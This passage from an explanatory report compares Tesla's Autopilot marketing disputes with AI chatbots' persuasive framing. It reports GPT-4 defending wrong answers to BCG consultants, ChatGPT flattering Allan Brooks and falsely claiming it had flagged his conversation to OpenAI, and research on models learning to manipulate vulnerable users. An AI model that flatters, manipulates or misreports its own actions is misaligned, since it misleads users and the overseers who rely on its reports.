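
### Sixty days to change a word

On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted Cox's findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence, so the Fremont factory could keep running. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days. The department did not demand another change to "Full Self-Driving", because Tesla had already begun calling the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

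Tesla had 60 days, the figure the California DMV gave in its December release and again in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Sixty days from 16 December is 14 February, which was also the last day Tesla could seek court review, according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). Several news organisations reported 90 days instead. That figure may have come from the sales suspension, which the DMV held off for 90 days, according to the same story.

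Insurance Journal reported that Tesla could satisfy the DMV by confirming either that it had stopped using the name Autopilot for its driver assistance software or that its cars could operate without a human actively monitoring them. The DMV's complaint was that Tesla's wording didn't match what its cars could do. Changing either the wording or the cars could in principle have resolved it, but only changing the wording was realistic within 60 days.

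The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, told reporters why the department had limited the threatened suspension to sales: "We felt that the leverage via the sales channel was sufficient to get compliance" (quoted by Stumpf (2025) in *Tesla Ordered To Rename Autopilot Or Face Sales Suspension In California*). Tesla had registered more than 135,000 new cars in California in the first nine months of 2025, or about 15,000 a month, and few companies would give up a month of sales to keep a product name.

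On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would keep both licences. By then Tesla had gone further than the order required. In January it had dropped Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. It also stopped selling FSD outright for $8,000 and offered it only by subscription, at $99 a month. Electrek suspects that Tesla had commercial reasons for this, since a driver who wants automated steering now has to subscribe. (The older packages remained on sale in Europe.)

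Tesla had meanwhile filed a complaint, dated 13 February, asking the Los Angeles County Superior Court to throw out the order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser. heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* gives the case number as 26STCP00629. The company wants to be able to use both names again. It argues that the department never proved that California consumers were actually confused, and it repeats the points about warnings and the department's years of silence.

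Tesla complied with the order and then sued over it one day before its time for seeking review ran out. Electrek finds this contradictory, but the deadline is a simpler explanation, and a company can change its website to protect its sales while still believing the order was wrong. Tesla also has a practical reason to want the finding overturned, since people suing over crashes can quote it. The DMV said it would defend the ruling, and the suit appears to be still undecided.

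### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving about 100 miles home from an office in Boca Raton in a Model S with Autopilot on. In Key Largo, a few miles from home, McGee dropped a phone and was distracted by it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended in a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at around 60 miles an hour. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and Dillon Angulo were on a date and standing beside the Tahoe. The collision killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the crash.

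McGee settled with the victims. Angulo and the Benavides family also sued Tesla in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. An order by the court lists the four claims in their amended complaint: defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. Only the last is directly about false statements. The case was mainly about product liability, and the marketing helped to explain why a driver had trusted the product.

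The plaintiffs' lawyers told jurors that Tesla had misrepresented Autopilot, leading McGee to believe it would prevent a mistake like this one. McGee testified that Autopilot had "failed him", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Appeals $243 Million Autopilot Crash Verdict* (2025). The jury also heard statements by Elon Musk. Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reported that the lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said in closing arguments that even the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people.

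Other evidence was about the car. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, testified that Tesla had done too little to prevent misuse. At the time of the crash, the company did not use geofencing, which would have switched Autopilot off on unsuitable roads (Transport Topics, *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*). Jurors also saw data recovered from the car showing that Autopilot had plotted a path straight through the couple.

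Tesla blamed McGee entirely. McGee was speeding, looking for the phone, and pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot.

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensatory damages for the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla owed a third, about $43 million. It also imposed $200 million in punitive damages, all against Tesla, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. The $329 million in some headlines is the total verdict, including McGee's share of the compensatory damages.

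According to *Tesla on Trial*, a website that tracks lawsuits against the company, the jury blamed Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and for monitoring their attention poorly. Both are faults in the car, so the verdict is not a finding that advertising caused the crash, although it is sometimes described that way. The marketing evidence may have made jurors less willing to blame only McGee, and it may have raised the punitive award. Juries do not explain their verdicts, so there is no way to tell how much it mattered.

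McGee survived the crash and could tell the jury how Autopilot had seemed to him as he drove, which is evidence that crash investigators rarely get. His testimony deserves some caution, since a driver who has killed someone has an obvious motive to share the blame, even after settling.

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or cut the damages. "Auto manufacturers do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers," it wrote. It also argued that Musk's statements had prejudiced the jury. Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial and has since settled at least four other Autopilot crash cases.

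The case is pending before the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The Chamber argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues that nothing Tesla did was reprehensible enough to punish, especially as the jury put most of the blame on the driver. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If they mean three times Tesla's own share of the compensatory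 damages, the punitive award would fall from $200 million to about $128 million.

### Why the words were easy to reach, and what they left alone

California's case was manageable largely because Tesla's claims were published text. The DMV could copy the offending sentence into its accusation, and Cox could examine the tense of a verb. The sentence was on Tesla's own website and Tesla held the licence, so it was clear whose claim it was. Everyone who opened the page saw the same text, so the judge could consider how a reasonable reader would understand it without tracing actual readers. Tesla could fix the problem by deleting or rewording the sentence. It had already revised the name "Full Self-Driving" more than once, which Cox took as a sign that another change would be no great burden. A case against the accountant's chatbot would be harder, because its assurance went to one person and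 there may be no page to take down.

Even when a marketing claim is public and fixed, buyers who want compensation can have trouble suing over it as a group. In a separate federal lawsuit, California customers say that Tesla misled them by claiming on its website that every car built since October 2016 had the hardware for full self-driving. Judge Rita Lin let thousands of them sue as a class, reasoning that they had probably seen the claim. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision on 16 October 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the three judges saw too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen. They did not decide whether the claim was false. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

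So Tesla may have shown everyone the same message without every customer having read it. The DMV could ignore this problem because it was asking Tesla to change the wording. Customers suing as a group for refunds have to address who read the message, and a single buyer who paid $8,000 for software will seldom find it worthwhile to sue a carmaker alone. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* had to explain only one driver's trust, but they could bring the case only because one person had died and another had been badly hurt.

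California's remedy was also slow. Tesla had been using the name Autopilot for about eleven years when the DMV issued its decision, and more than three of those years passed after the first accusations. Several years' worth of buyers had chosen their cars and formed their driving habits in the meantime. (Britain's Parliament has chosen to create criminal offences for this sort of marketing, which might deter a company earlier.)

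The order was also narrow. Tesla had to change its marketing, but not how the car steers, how it monitors the driver or what it displays on the dashboard. The DMV judged compliance by Tesla's wording, not by whether drivers had started watching the road more closely. A driver who bought a Tesla in 2021 and has had years of uneventful motorway trips is unlikely to watch more closely because the company has edited its website. New buyers may start out more cautious, but the name they now see, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", still contains the phrase that Cox called false.

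## Consultants who challenged GPT-4's answers

Unlike a Tesla driver, who can check the car's steering by watching the road, someone who doubts a chatbot's answer will often just ask the chatbot. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo and five co-authors, examines what happened when staff at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. It reports that GPT-4 tended to defend its original answer, even when that answer was wrong, and did so more intensely as the consultants pressed harder. The paper calls this "persuasion bombing".

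The consultants did the work in May and June 2023, so the study can't show how a current chatbot would reply. But it recorded professionals checking an AI system's work in the way many people would try first.

### The clothing company

The conversations came from a larger experiment with 758 BCG consultants, which *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes. About half of them worked on a task that suited GPT-4. The other 373 worked on a task that the researchers had designed to make GPT-4 fail. These consultants had to write to the chief executive of Kleding, a fictitious clothing company, recommending which of its three brands (men's, women's or children's) to invest in. They received notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. A consultant who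 pasted everything into GPT-4 and asked for a recommendation was likely to get the wrong brand.

The researchers decided at random who could use GPT-4. Of the consultants without it, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those given only GPT-4. A third group, given GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts, did worst, at 60%, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. Graders who had not been told the right answer found the GPT-4 users' memos more coherent and persuasive, including those that recommended the wrong brand.

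This is strong evidence that access to GPT-4 caused overreliance on this task. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when people challenge the system, because a consultant could copy GPT-4's first answer into the memo without arguing about it. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, classed 27% of the GPT-4 users as "self-automators", who handed over the whole job and made small edits at most. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 44% of these self-automators changed nothing. The proportion of self-automators in ordinary offices may be higher because, as Lifshitz says in Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, these were diligent people who knew that researchers were watching.

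### How many people challenged it

*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the size of the study as 244 consultants, while *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* (Walsh) gives it as 72. Both figures can be right if they refer to different groups. In the larger experiment, 244 people had GPT-4 for the Kleding task (119 without the training and 125 with it). The 72 are the consultants who tried to validate its output, and only their conversations include GPT-4's responses to a challenge.

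Walsh also attributes 4,339 prompts to the 72, or about 60 each. This is hard to believe because GPT-4 users spent 26 to 31 minutes on the task on average, so the 72 would have been sending a message roughly every half-minute while also reading the replies. The prompts probably came from all 244, at about 18 each, since Candelon and colleagues give "nearly 5,000" interactions for that whole group.

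A newsletter from Skills4Good AI, a company that sells courses on checking AI output, reports 132 validation attempts. If that is right, the 72 consultants averaged fewer than two attempts each. Each made at least one, so no more than 30 can have made three or more. Unless the researchers counted several messages in a row as one attempt, their evidence about how GPT-4 responded to repeated pressure comes from at most 30 people.

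### What the consultants asked and what came back

The consultants checked GPT-4's work in three ways. Some fact-checked it, for example by asking it to verify a figure. Some pointed out an inconsistency, such as a conclusion that didn't fit the data. Others disagreed and argued for a different view. Unlike a bare request to double-check, quoting a conflicting interview gives the model new information and a reason to change its answer.

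The researchers sorted the tactics in GPT-4's replies under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal:

- **Credibility.** GPT-4 apologised for errors but described them as minor, laid out its calculations, or shifted the blame ("it seems you did not provide any financial data").
- **Logic.** It produced comparisons and precise-looking figures, and reframed its analysis in ways that supported the original conclusion.
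- **Emotion.** It praised the consultants' contributions, echoed their language and wrote about what "we" were doing together.

Some replies also contained large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had requested. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that this material could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

An invented example illustrates the three stages of escalation that Walsh describes. A consultant asks which brand to choose, and GPT-4 recommends menswear because menswear sales have grown fastest. The consultant remembers an interview in which a manager attributed that growth to a single large order, and asks GPT-4 to check its recommendation. GPT-4 replies with a new table of growth rates, some remarks about the wider clothing market, and the same recommendation. The table may be accurate, but it comes from the same spreadsheet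 and doesn't show whether one large order caused the growth.

The consultant now quotes the interview. GPT-4 apologises for the oversight, compliments the consultant on an important observation, says it has taken the point into account, and still recommends menswear. When the consultant objects again, the reply combines all of these approaches: it sets out the analysis in numbered steps, repeats the growth figures, mentions what "we" have established, and recommends menswear again. The consultant, who still has a memo to finish, now has far more text in favour of menswear than at the start but no answer about the large order.

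The apology is probably the most misleading part, because it looks like a correction. A hurried reader who sees GPT-4's phrase "You are correct in your assessment" could easily assume that the new recommendation takes the objection into account. This is an unusual form of sycophancy, because GPT-4 agreed with the user but kept its own answer instead of giving the one the user wanted.

### Whether the defence changed anyone's decision

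All of this coding describes what GPT-4 wrote, and the evidence that its words changed decisions is weaker. Candelon and colleagues write that some "cyborgs", the 60% of users who worked with GPT-4 throughout the task, asked it to check its own work and were convinced by its confident justification of a wrong answer. They say this happened "sometimes" and give no figure. Randazzo suggested to Walsh that other users are "just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output, which would mean they relied on GPT-4 without trusting it much.

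To measure the effect on decisions, researchers would need to know which brand each consultant favoured before and after the challenge. They can't tell this from the final memo, because a consultant who recommended the wrong brand may have been talked out of the right one or may have preferred the wrong one all along.

The experiment also had no suitable comparison group for measuring the effect of GPT-4's defences. Its control group had no AI, which is the right comparison for the effect of having GPT-4 at all. Some of the challengers would have needed a version that replied neutrally, perhaps by listing the evidence for and against each brand. The number of tactics may also rise in any long conversation because there is more material to repeat. A fair test would compare the consultants who objected with others who sent the same number of ordinary follow-up questions.

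The researchers also picked a task that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, which makes its persistence look bad. The same persistence would have been useful if GPT-4 had been right and the consultant mistaken. A supervisor needs a system that backs down more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

Even then, the supervisor has to interpret the reply carefully. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 answers out of 100 right, and its user challenges every one. It backs down on 60% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, so it abandons 12 wrong answers and 24 right ones. An abandoned answer is therefore still twice as likely to be right as wrong. Of the 64 answers the chatbot stands by, 56 are right, so the user can be somewhat more confident in those, at 87.5% accuracy compared with 80% for the full set.

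If the chatbot defended all 100 answers, 80% of the defended answers would be right, the same as before the user asked. Skills4Good AI claims that GPT-4 escalated "without exception" in 132 attempts. That claim deserves some suspicion given what the company sells, but if it is roughly true, GPT-4's defence carried almost no information about whether the answer was correct. A consultant could still feel that the answer had passed a test.

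### Persuasion or a requested explanation

Walsh notes that many of the exchanges were requests for clarification or justification. A consultant who asks why GPT-4 chose menswear is asking for an argument, so it is hard to fault GPT-4 for giving one. Downes (2026) makes this objection in a short commentary, arguing that language models imitate how people respond when told to validate their answers, and that a business student might also defend an approach against a professor. He also doubts that the case had a correct answer, which is less convincing because about 84% of the consultants who worked without AI picked the same one of three brands. Their agreement doesn't prove that they were right, but it suggests that the documents favored one brand fairly clearly.

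*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) follows a common definition in which persuasion has to be intentional. Transcripts can't show whether GPT-4 had any intention, or whether a language model can have one, but they can show persuasive framing, which is wording that makes a claim seem more trustworthy whether or not anyone intended it.

A calculation that the consultant asked to see helps them judge the answer because they can check it, whereas compliments and promises of transparency do not help. Unrequested analysis is harder to classify. An extra table might contain the decisive fact, but it also takes time to read and can make a weak case look thorough. So Downes is right about some of what the researchers coded, but a request for reasons does not explain the compliments.

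Lifshitz makes a stronger claim, telling Walsh that systems like GPT-4 are designed for "adoption and stickiness". The transcripts are consistent with this but can't prove it, because training a model on users' approval could produce flattering replies even if nobody at the company wanted them.

### Testing newer models

Downes also complains that the study used a 2023 model, and this is a serious limitation. The consultants used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, on its default settings. Companies have since changed their models and how they train them. A newer model might defend its wrong answers less, or abandon its right answers too easily.

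*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) has a better design than the BCG task, which could not tell these failures apart. It tracks a model's position over several turns of pushback, some of it correct and some misleading. A model scores well only if it accepts the correct objections and resists the misleading ones, so a model that never changes its position or always agrees will not score well.

Such a test measures what the model does but not what the supervisor believes afterwards. A model could handle 99 objections out of 100 correctly and defend one bad answer persuasively. By then its users would have good reason to accept its defences, much as Tesla drivers relax after thousands of miles without trouble, and they might be less likely to catch the bad answer than the consultants were in 2023.

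### When checking produces the sales pitch

Tesla's advertising reached drivers regardless of how closely they watched the road, but consultants in the BCG study saw GPT-4's defences because they had tried to check its work. GPT-4's replies also addressed each consultant's particular objection, or appeared to, which no advertisement written in advance could do. The consultants who took the most care in the conversation therefore saw the most persuasive framing, while a self-automator who accepted the first answer saw hardly any.

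This is a good reason to check GPT-4's answers without relying on GPT-4. The most accurate GPT-4 users were the "centaurs", the 14% who kept control of the analysis and used GPT-4 only for particular tasks. One asked it how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. But there were only about 34 centaurs, and they chose their own way of working, so they may just have been better analysts.

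The researchers recommend fact-checking outside the chat and asking the model for neutral, academic replies. They also suggest that companies use "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise the first one's output. A judge agent would at least produce the opposing case, but the supervisor would then have two fluent arguments to assess instead of one. The accountant with the memo would be safer going back to the ledger and redoing the sums.

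## Allan Brooks, GPT-4o and reassurance learned from user approval

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto, came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. ChatGPT had praised the idea from the first day. Brooks had doubts and asked it more than 50 times over three weeks whether the discovery was real, and each time it reassured him. Unlike the BCG consultants, who had no particular reason to want GPT-4's answer to be right, Brooks might have become rich if ChatGPT had been right.

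### Fifty requests for a reality check

Brooks gave his full chat history to The New York Times, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints the newspaper's analysis. The conversation began on 6 May, when he asked ChatGPT to explain pi after watching a video with his son. He said that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional eight hours after his first question. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". He spent about 300 hours in the conversation over 21 days, writing 90,000 words and receiving more than a million.

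Brooks also asked for proof. ChatGPT wrote programs to break encryption with his ideas and reported success even though they made little progress. He then wrote to the National Security Agency and other bodies to warn them. The Times showed the formulas and programs to the mathematician Terence Tao, who found that they mixed the technical meanings of terms with looser ones. Brooks lacked the training to spot this or otherwise check the mathematics, and only one of the experts he contacted replied, so he kept asking ChatGPT.

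ChatGPT described itself in some of its replies. On 13 May, Brooks asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, which his lawyers filed against OpenAI, quotes the answer: "No, I'm not roleplaying — and you're not hallucinating this." ChatGPT added that a mere storytelling engine would not have left him debugging code, and that the code would still work outside the chat. Six days later, when Brooks mentioned that his brother thought he was manic, ChatGPT listed his requests for peer review and verification among the reasons he was not.

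In the first week Brooks also reached the limit of the free version. ChatGPT told him that upgrading would "let us collaborate almost like lab partners", and he began paying $20 a month. ChatGPT was proposing a sale, so its message was much closer to an ordinary advertisement than anything the accountant's chatbot wrote.

Brooks eventually described the discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance of its being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". This doesn't show that Gemini was the more honest product. When the Times fed excerpts of the conversation to Gemini and to Anthropic's Claude, both carried on much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had seen the whole story at once, in a first message, instead of helping to build it. (The test gave each system fewer than 20 messages of context, so it is only a rough imitation of a three-week conversation.)

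### The reports that OpenAI never received

After his belief collapsed, Brooks asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and later that "multiple critical flags have been submitted". When he asked for proof, it told him the conversation was now marked for human review as a high-severity incident.

None of this was true. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the full transcript and published an analysis in October 2025. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* that Adler had worked at the company for four years and knew that ChatGPT lacked this ability. Yet the replies were so insistent that he wondered whether ChatGPT had since gained it. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved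 an earlier version and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

ChatGPT's false claims to have reported the conversation to OpenAI were in one way worse than its praise. Brooks could have taken the mathematics to a mathematician, but only OpenAI could tell him whether it had received a report. Someone who believes a report has been sent may also see no need to send another. Brooks did email the company himself, and after several formulaic answers a support agent acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". By then ChatGPT had already admitted to reinforcing a false story, but its next statements about itself were no more reliable.

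Adler also ran OpenAI's classifiers, programs that label text automatically, on one long conversation containing more than 200 of ChatGPT's messages. They flagged 83% of the messages for over-validating Brooks, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for affirming that he was unique. The rates varied between conversations, so these figures may not be typical of the whole transcript. OpenAI's tools could detect the pattern, but according to Adler, the company had not connected them to the rest of its safety system.

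### What the lawsuit adds to the transcript

Anyone with the chat log can confirm the replies quoted so far, but the log can't establish what anyone at OpenAI intended. The lawyers at Tech Justice Law Project allege that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic", knew that some users would become psychotic, and sold it "without a single warning". OpenAI's safety research lead told the Times that the company optimises for people coming back regularly, not for hours of continuous use.

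The complaint's claim about warnings is too strong, because a line at the bottom of every conversation read "ChatGPT can make mistakes". That warning was feeble beside ChatGPT's firm assurances that the work was sound, much like a small grey disclaimer under a film of a man letting go of the wheel. After the belief collapsed, ChatGPT listed what Brooks had been through, including skipped meals and calls to security agencies, and the lawyers treat this as a sign that OpenAI knew about his condition. This argument is weaker still, because Brooks had typed those details into the chat himself and the model could repeat them without any employee having read them.

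The cause of his distress is also in dispute. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages for the Times saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks disagreed about the cannabis, and his therapist did not think he was psychotic.

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists *Brooks v. OpenAI* among a group of ChatGPT product liability cases. A judge granted the petition to coordinate the cases and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the allegations yet. (State attorneys general have brought separate suits that cite sycophancy.)

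### How a slight preference becomes a habit

A company can train a chatbot to be reassuring without intending to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of training. The model first learns from a large set of ideal responses written by people or other models. Then it writes its own responses, OpenAI scores them using several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

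One common signal comes from people who compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any reply. The bigger the gap between two scores, the bigger the majority it predicts would prefer the higher-scoring reply. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly, because the model can score far more replies than people could read.

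Suppose the accountant asks whether the figures in a memo are right, and the chatbot can reply either "I have checked these calculations and they are correct" or "I can't be certain, so please redo the sums." Before this training, the chatbot gives each reply half the time. Raters prefer the reassuring one, but only by 55 to 45.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for what training does next. The chatbot tries to earn a high score but pays a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. A number called β sets how hard training pushes towards the score relative to that penalty. With two replies and a common type of reward model, the formula reduces to:

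new odds of reassurance = original odds × (55/45)^β

| Strength of training (β) | Share of replies that reassure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

At a strength of 1, the chatbot reassures 55% of users, matching the share of raters who preferred the reassuring reply. At 20, it reassures almost everyone, although 45% of raters preferred the cautious reply.

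The process amplifies any bias in the ratings, in either direction. If raters had preferred caution by 55 to 45, the same training at 20 would have cut reassurance to 2%. The result also depends on how often the chatbot gave reassurance before training. One that originally reassured one user in 100,000 would still reassure only about one in 1,800 afterward. Shapira and colleagues find more generally that amplification nearly vanishes when the original model is confident regardless of what the user believes. That may be why a chatbot can keep to its answer on simple arithmetic but agree with a vague theory of time and number, where it has no settled answer.

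The figures in the example are invented, and real training mixes preferences with other signals, such as whether an answer is correct. But Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this shifted the chatbot's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

Nobody in the example needs to have written the sentence about checking or decided that the chatbot should use it. The raters may even have had a sensible reason for liking it, since a confident answer is often right. Unless they can see whether a check took place, though, they will reward a true "I have checked" and a false one equally. The result is persuasive framing that no particular person composed. (Some reassuring sentences may still have human authors, because people write part of the material for the first stage.)

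Brooks's questions expressed doubt, so a system trained like this could have agreed with him by saying he was right to worry. But a model responds to the whole conversation, and Shapira and colleagues allow that a user's position may build up over many messages. By the time Brooks first asked whether he sounded crazy, ChatGPT had already called one of his ideas "revolutionary", so the question probably looked more like a request for encouragement than a change of mind.

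Training on user approval can also produce a model that treats some users much worse than others. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that looked at average conversations could easily miss this. Such users are harder to identify in real life than in a simulation, so the experiment shows that this targeting is possible but doesn't establish that it happened to Brooks.

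### The update that users preferred

Less than two weeks before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update reached all users on 25 April 2025 and made ChatGPT flatter people so much that they complained.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked good on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

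The tests before release mostly came out well, but OpenAI's release process didn't include a test for sycophancy. Its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI did try the update on a small number of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that these users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. This trial could hardly have exposed the problem, because it measured whether the model pleased users, and a model that pleases people too much would do well on that measure.

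The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried the update, HH, and thought it felt off. They started an internal discussion about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their doubts against good metrics and released the update. A few days later, it described the release as "the wrong call".

### Four days, and then three months

OpenAI had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the update was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's background instructions, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours, so HH was fully withdrawn about four days after it had reached everyone.

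Tesla took more than three and a half years after the regulator's accusations to give up the name "Autopilot" in California, and most of that time went on a legal dispute. OpenAI replaced a model much faster because it agreed that something was wrong and nobody had to order it to act. The replacement still took a day, even though OpenAI was in a hurry, whereas a company can delete a sentence from its website in minutes if it wants to.

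Anyone can check whether a company has removed an advertising claim by opening the page. It is harder to tell whether a model has stopped flattering people. Restoring an older model only changes how often ChatGPT does it, and the version OpenAI restored also flattered people. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, because an older one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Brooks began his conversation about a week after GG became the default again.

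OpenAI released a less validating default model, GPT-5, in August, more than three months after withdrawing HH. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Raters' preferences and the company's commercial interests can therefore both favor a validating chatbot, even if every employee would prefer a candid one.

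### Sycophancy in 2026

In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), several recent models gave sycophantic answers 0% of the time, or close to it, on simple tests such as questions with a false premise. The paper takes this as a sign that the tests have become too easy. On ten open-ended questions from a harder benchmark, one of these models validated the user 80% of the time, compared with 30% for human respondents. Ten questions is a very small sample, but larger studies also find a lot of sycophancy.

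*FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in multi-turn conversations. With ordinary instructions, their failure rates for sycophancy ranged from 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). An instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini's rate to 7%, so developers can greatly reduce sycophancy without retraining a model. But in conversations designed to test for coldness, the same instruction raised Gemini's failure rate from under 6% to 42%. GPT-6 Astra did better on both measures, with its sycophancy rate falling from 27% to 3% and its coldness rate rising from about 1% to 16%. After the complaints about GPT-5, a company might well hesitate to accept more coldness in exchange for less sycophancy.

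Pressure from the user still affects how models answer. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) asked four models about dementia care in five versions of a prompt and scored the answers on seven criteria. Between the first version and the one with the most social pressure, GPT-5's score fell from 7.0 to 4.0 and Mistral Large's from 6.0 to 0.2. Under the most pressure, Mistral Large helped carry out the proposed measure without mentioning the risk of deceiving the patient. The decline was not steady, and most of the models scored above 5 at the fourth level, so a test with only moderate pressure could have made them look fairly safe.

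Sycophancy shows little sign of declining steadily over time. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more considerations for their view than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose from version 2.0 to 2.5, then returned to about the earlier level in 3.0. However, agreeable replies do not always change what people do. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, chatbots deliberately made more sycophantic did not polarise participants' choices.

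Researchers may also be measuring something different from what the public sees. Most automated tests use the API, the connection for software developers, rather than the consumer app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the two for four major models. One of its tests presents the same quarrel from each person's side and counts a model as sycophantic if it tells both people they were not in the wrong. If sycophancy differs between the API and the app, as the title states, a regulator who tests only the API could misjudge what a supervisor would read in the app.

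### Published rules on self-description

Developers publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec says models should avoid sycophancy and be open about their abilities and actions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks, and should assess Anthropic's products as candidly as anything else. ChatGPT clearly went against rules like these when it falsely told Brooks that it had submitted flags.

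A written rule gives OpenAI less direct control over a model than an edit gives it over a web page. When OpenAI rewards a model's replies, it weighs compliance with the Model Spec alongside other considerations, including whether users like the replies. It released HH even though the model broke the rule on sycophancy, because no test before release measured sycophancy.

A chatbot's claims about its own actions should be easier to test than its flattery, because the developer's software can record whether the chatbot ran a calculation before writing "I have checked". The developer could compare such claims with those records before releasing a model, and penalise the false ones in training.

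## Experiments that change only what the system says

The BCG transcripts and Allan Brooks's chat history contain plenty of persuasive framing, but they can't show how much difference it made. Experiments can estimate this better by giving different groups the same answers with different framing.

### The same answer with and without a hedge

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from an invented AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. One group saw the answers without hedges. In a second group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In a third group, the hedges were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer was the same for all three groups, and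 everyone could search the web.

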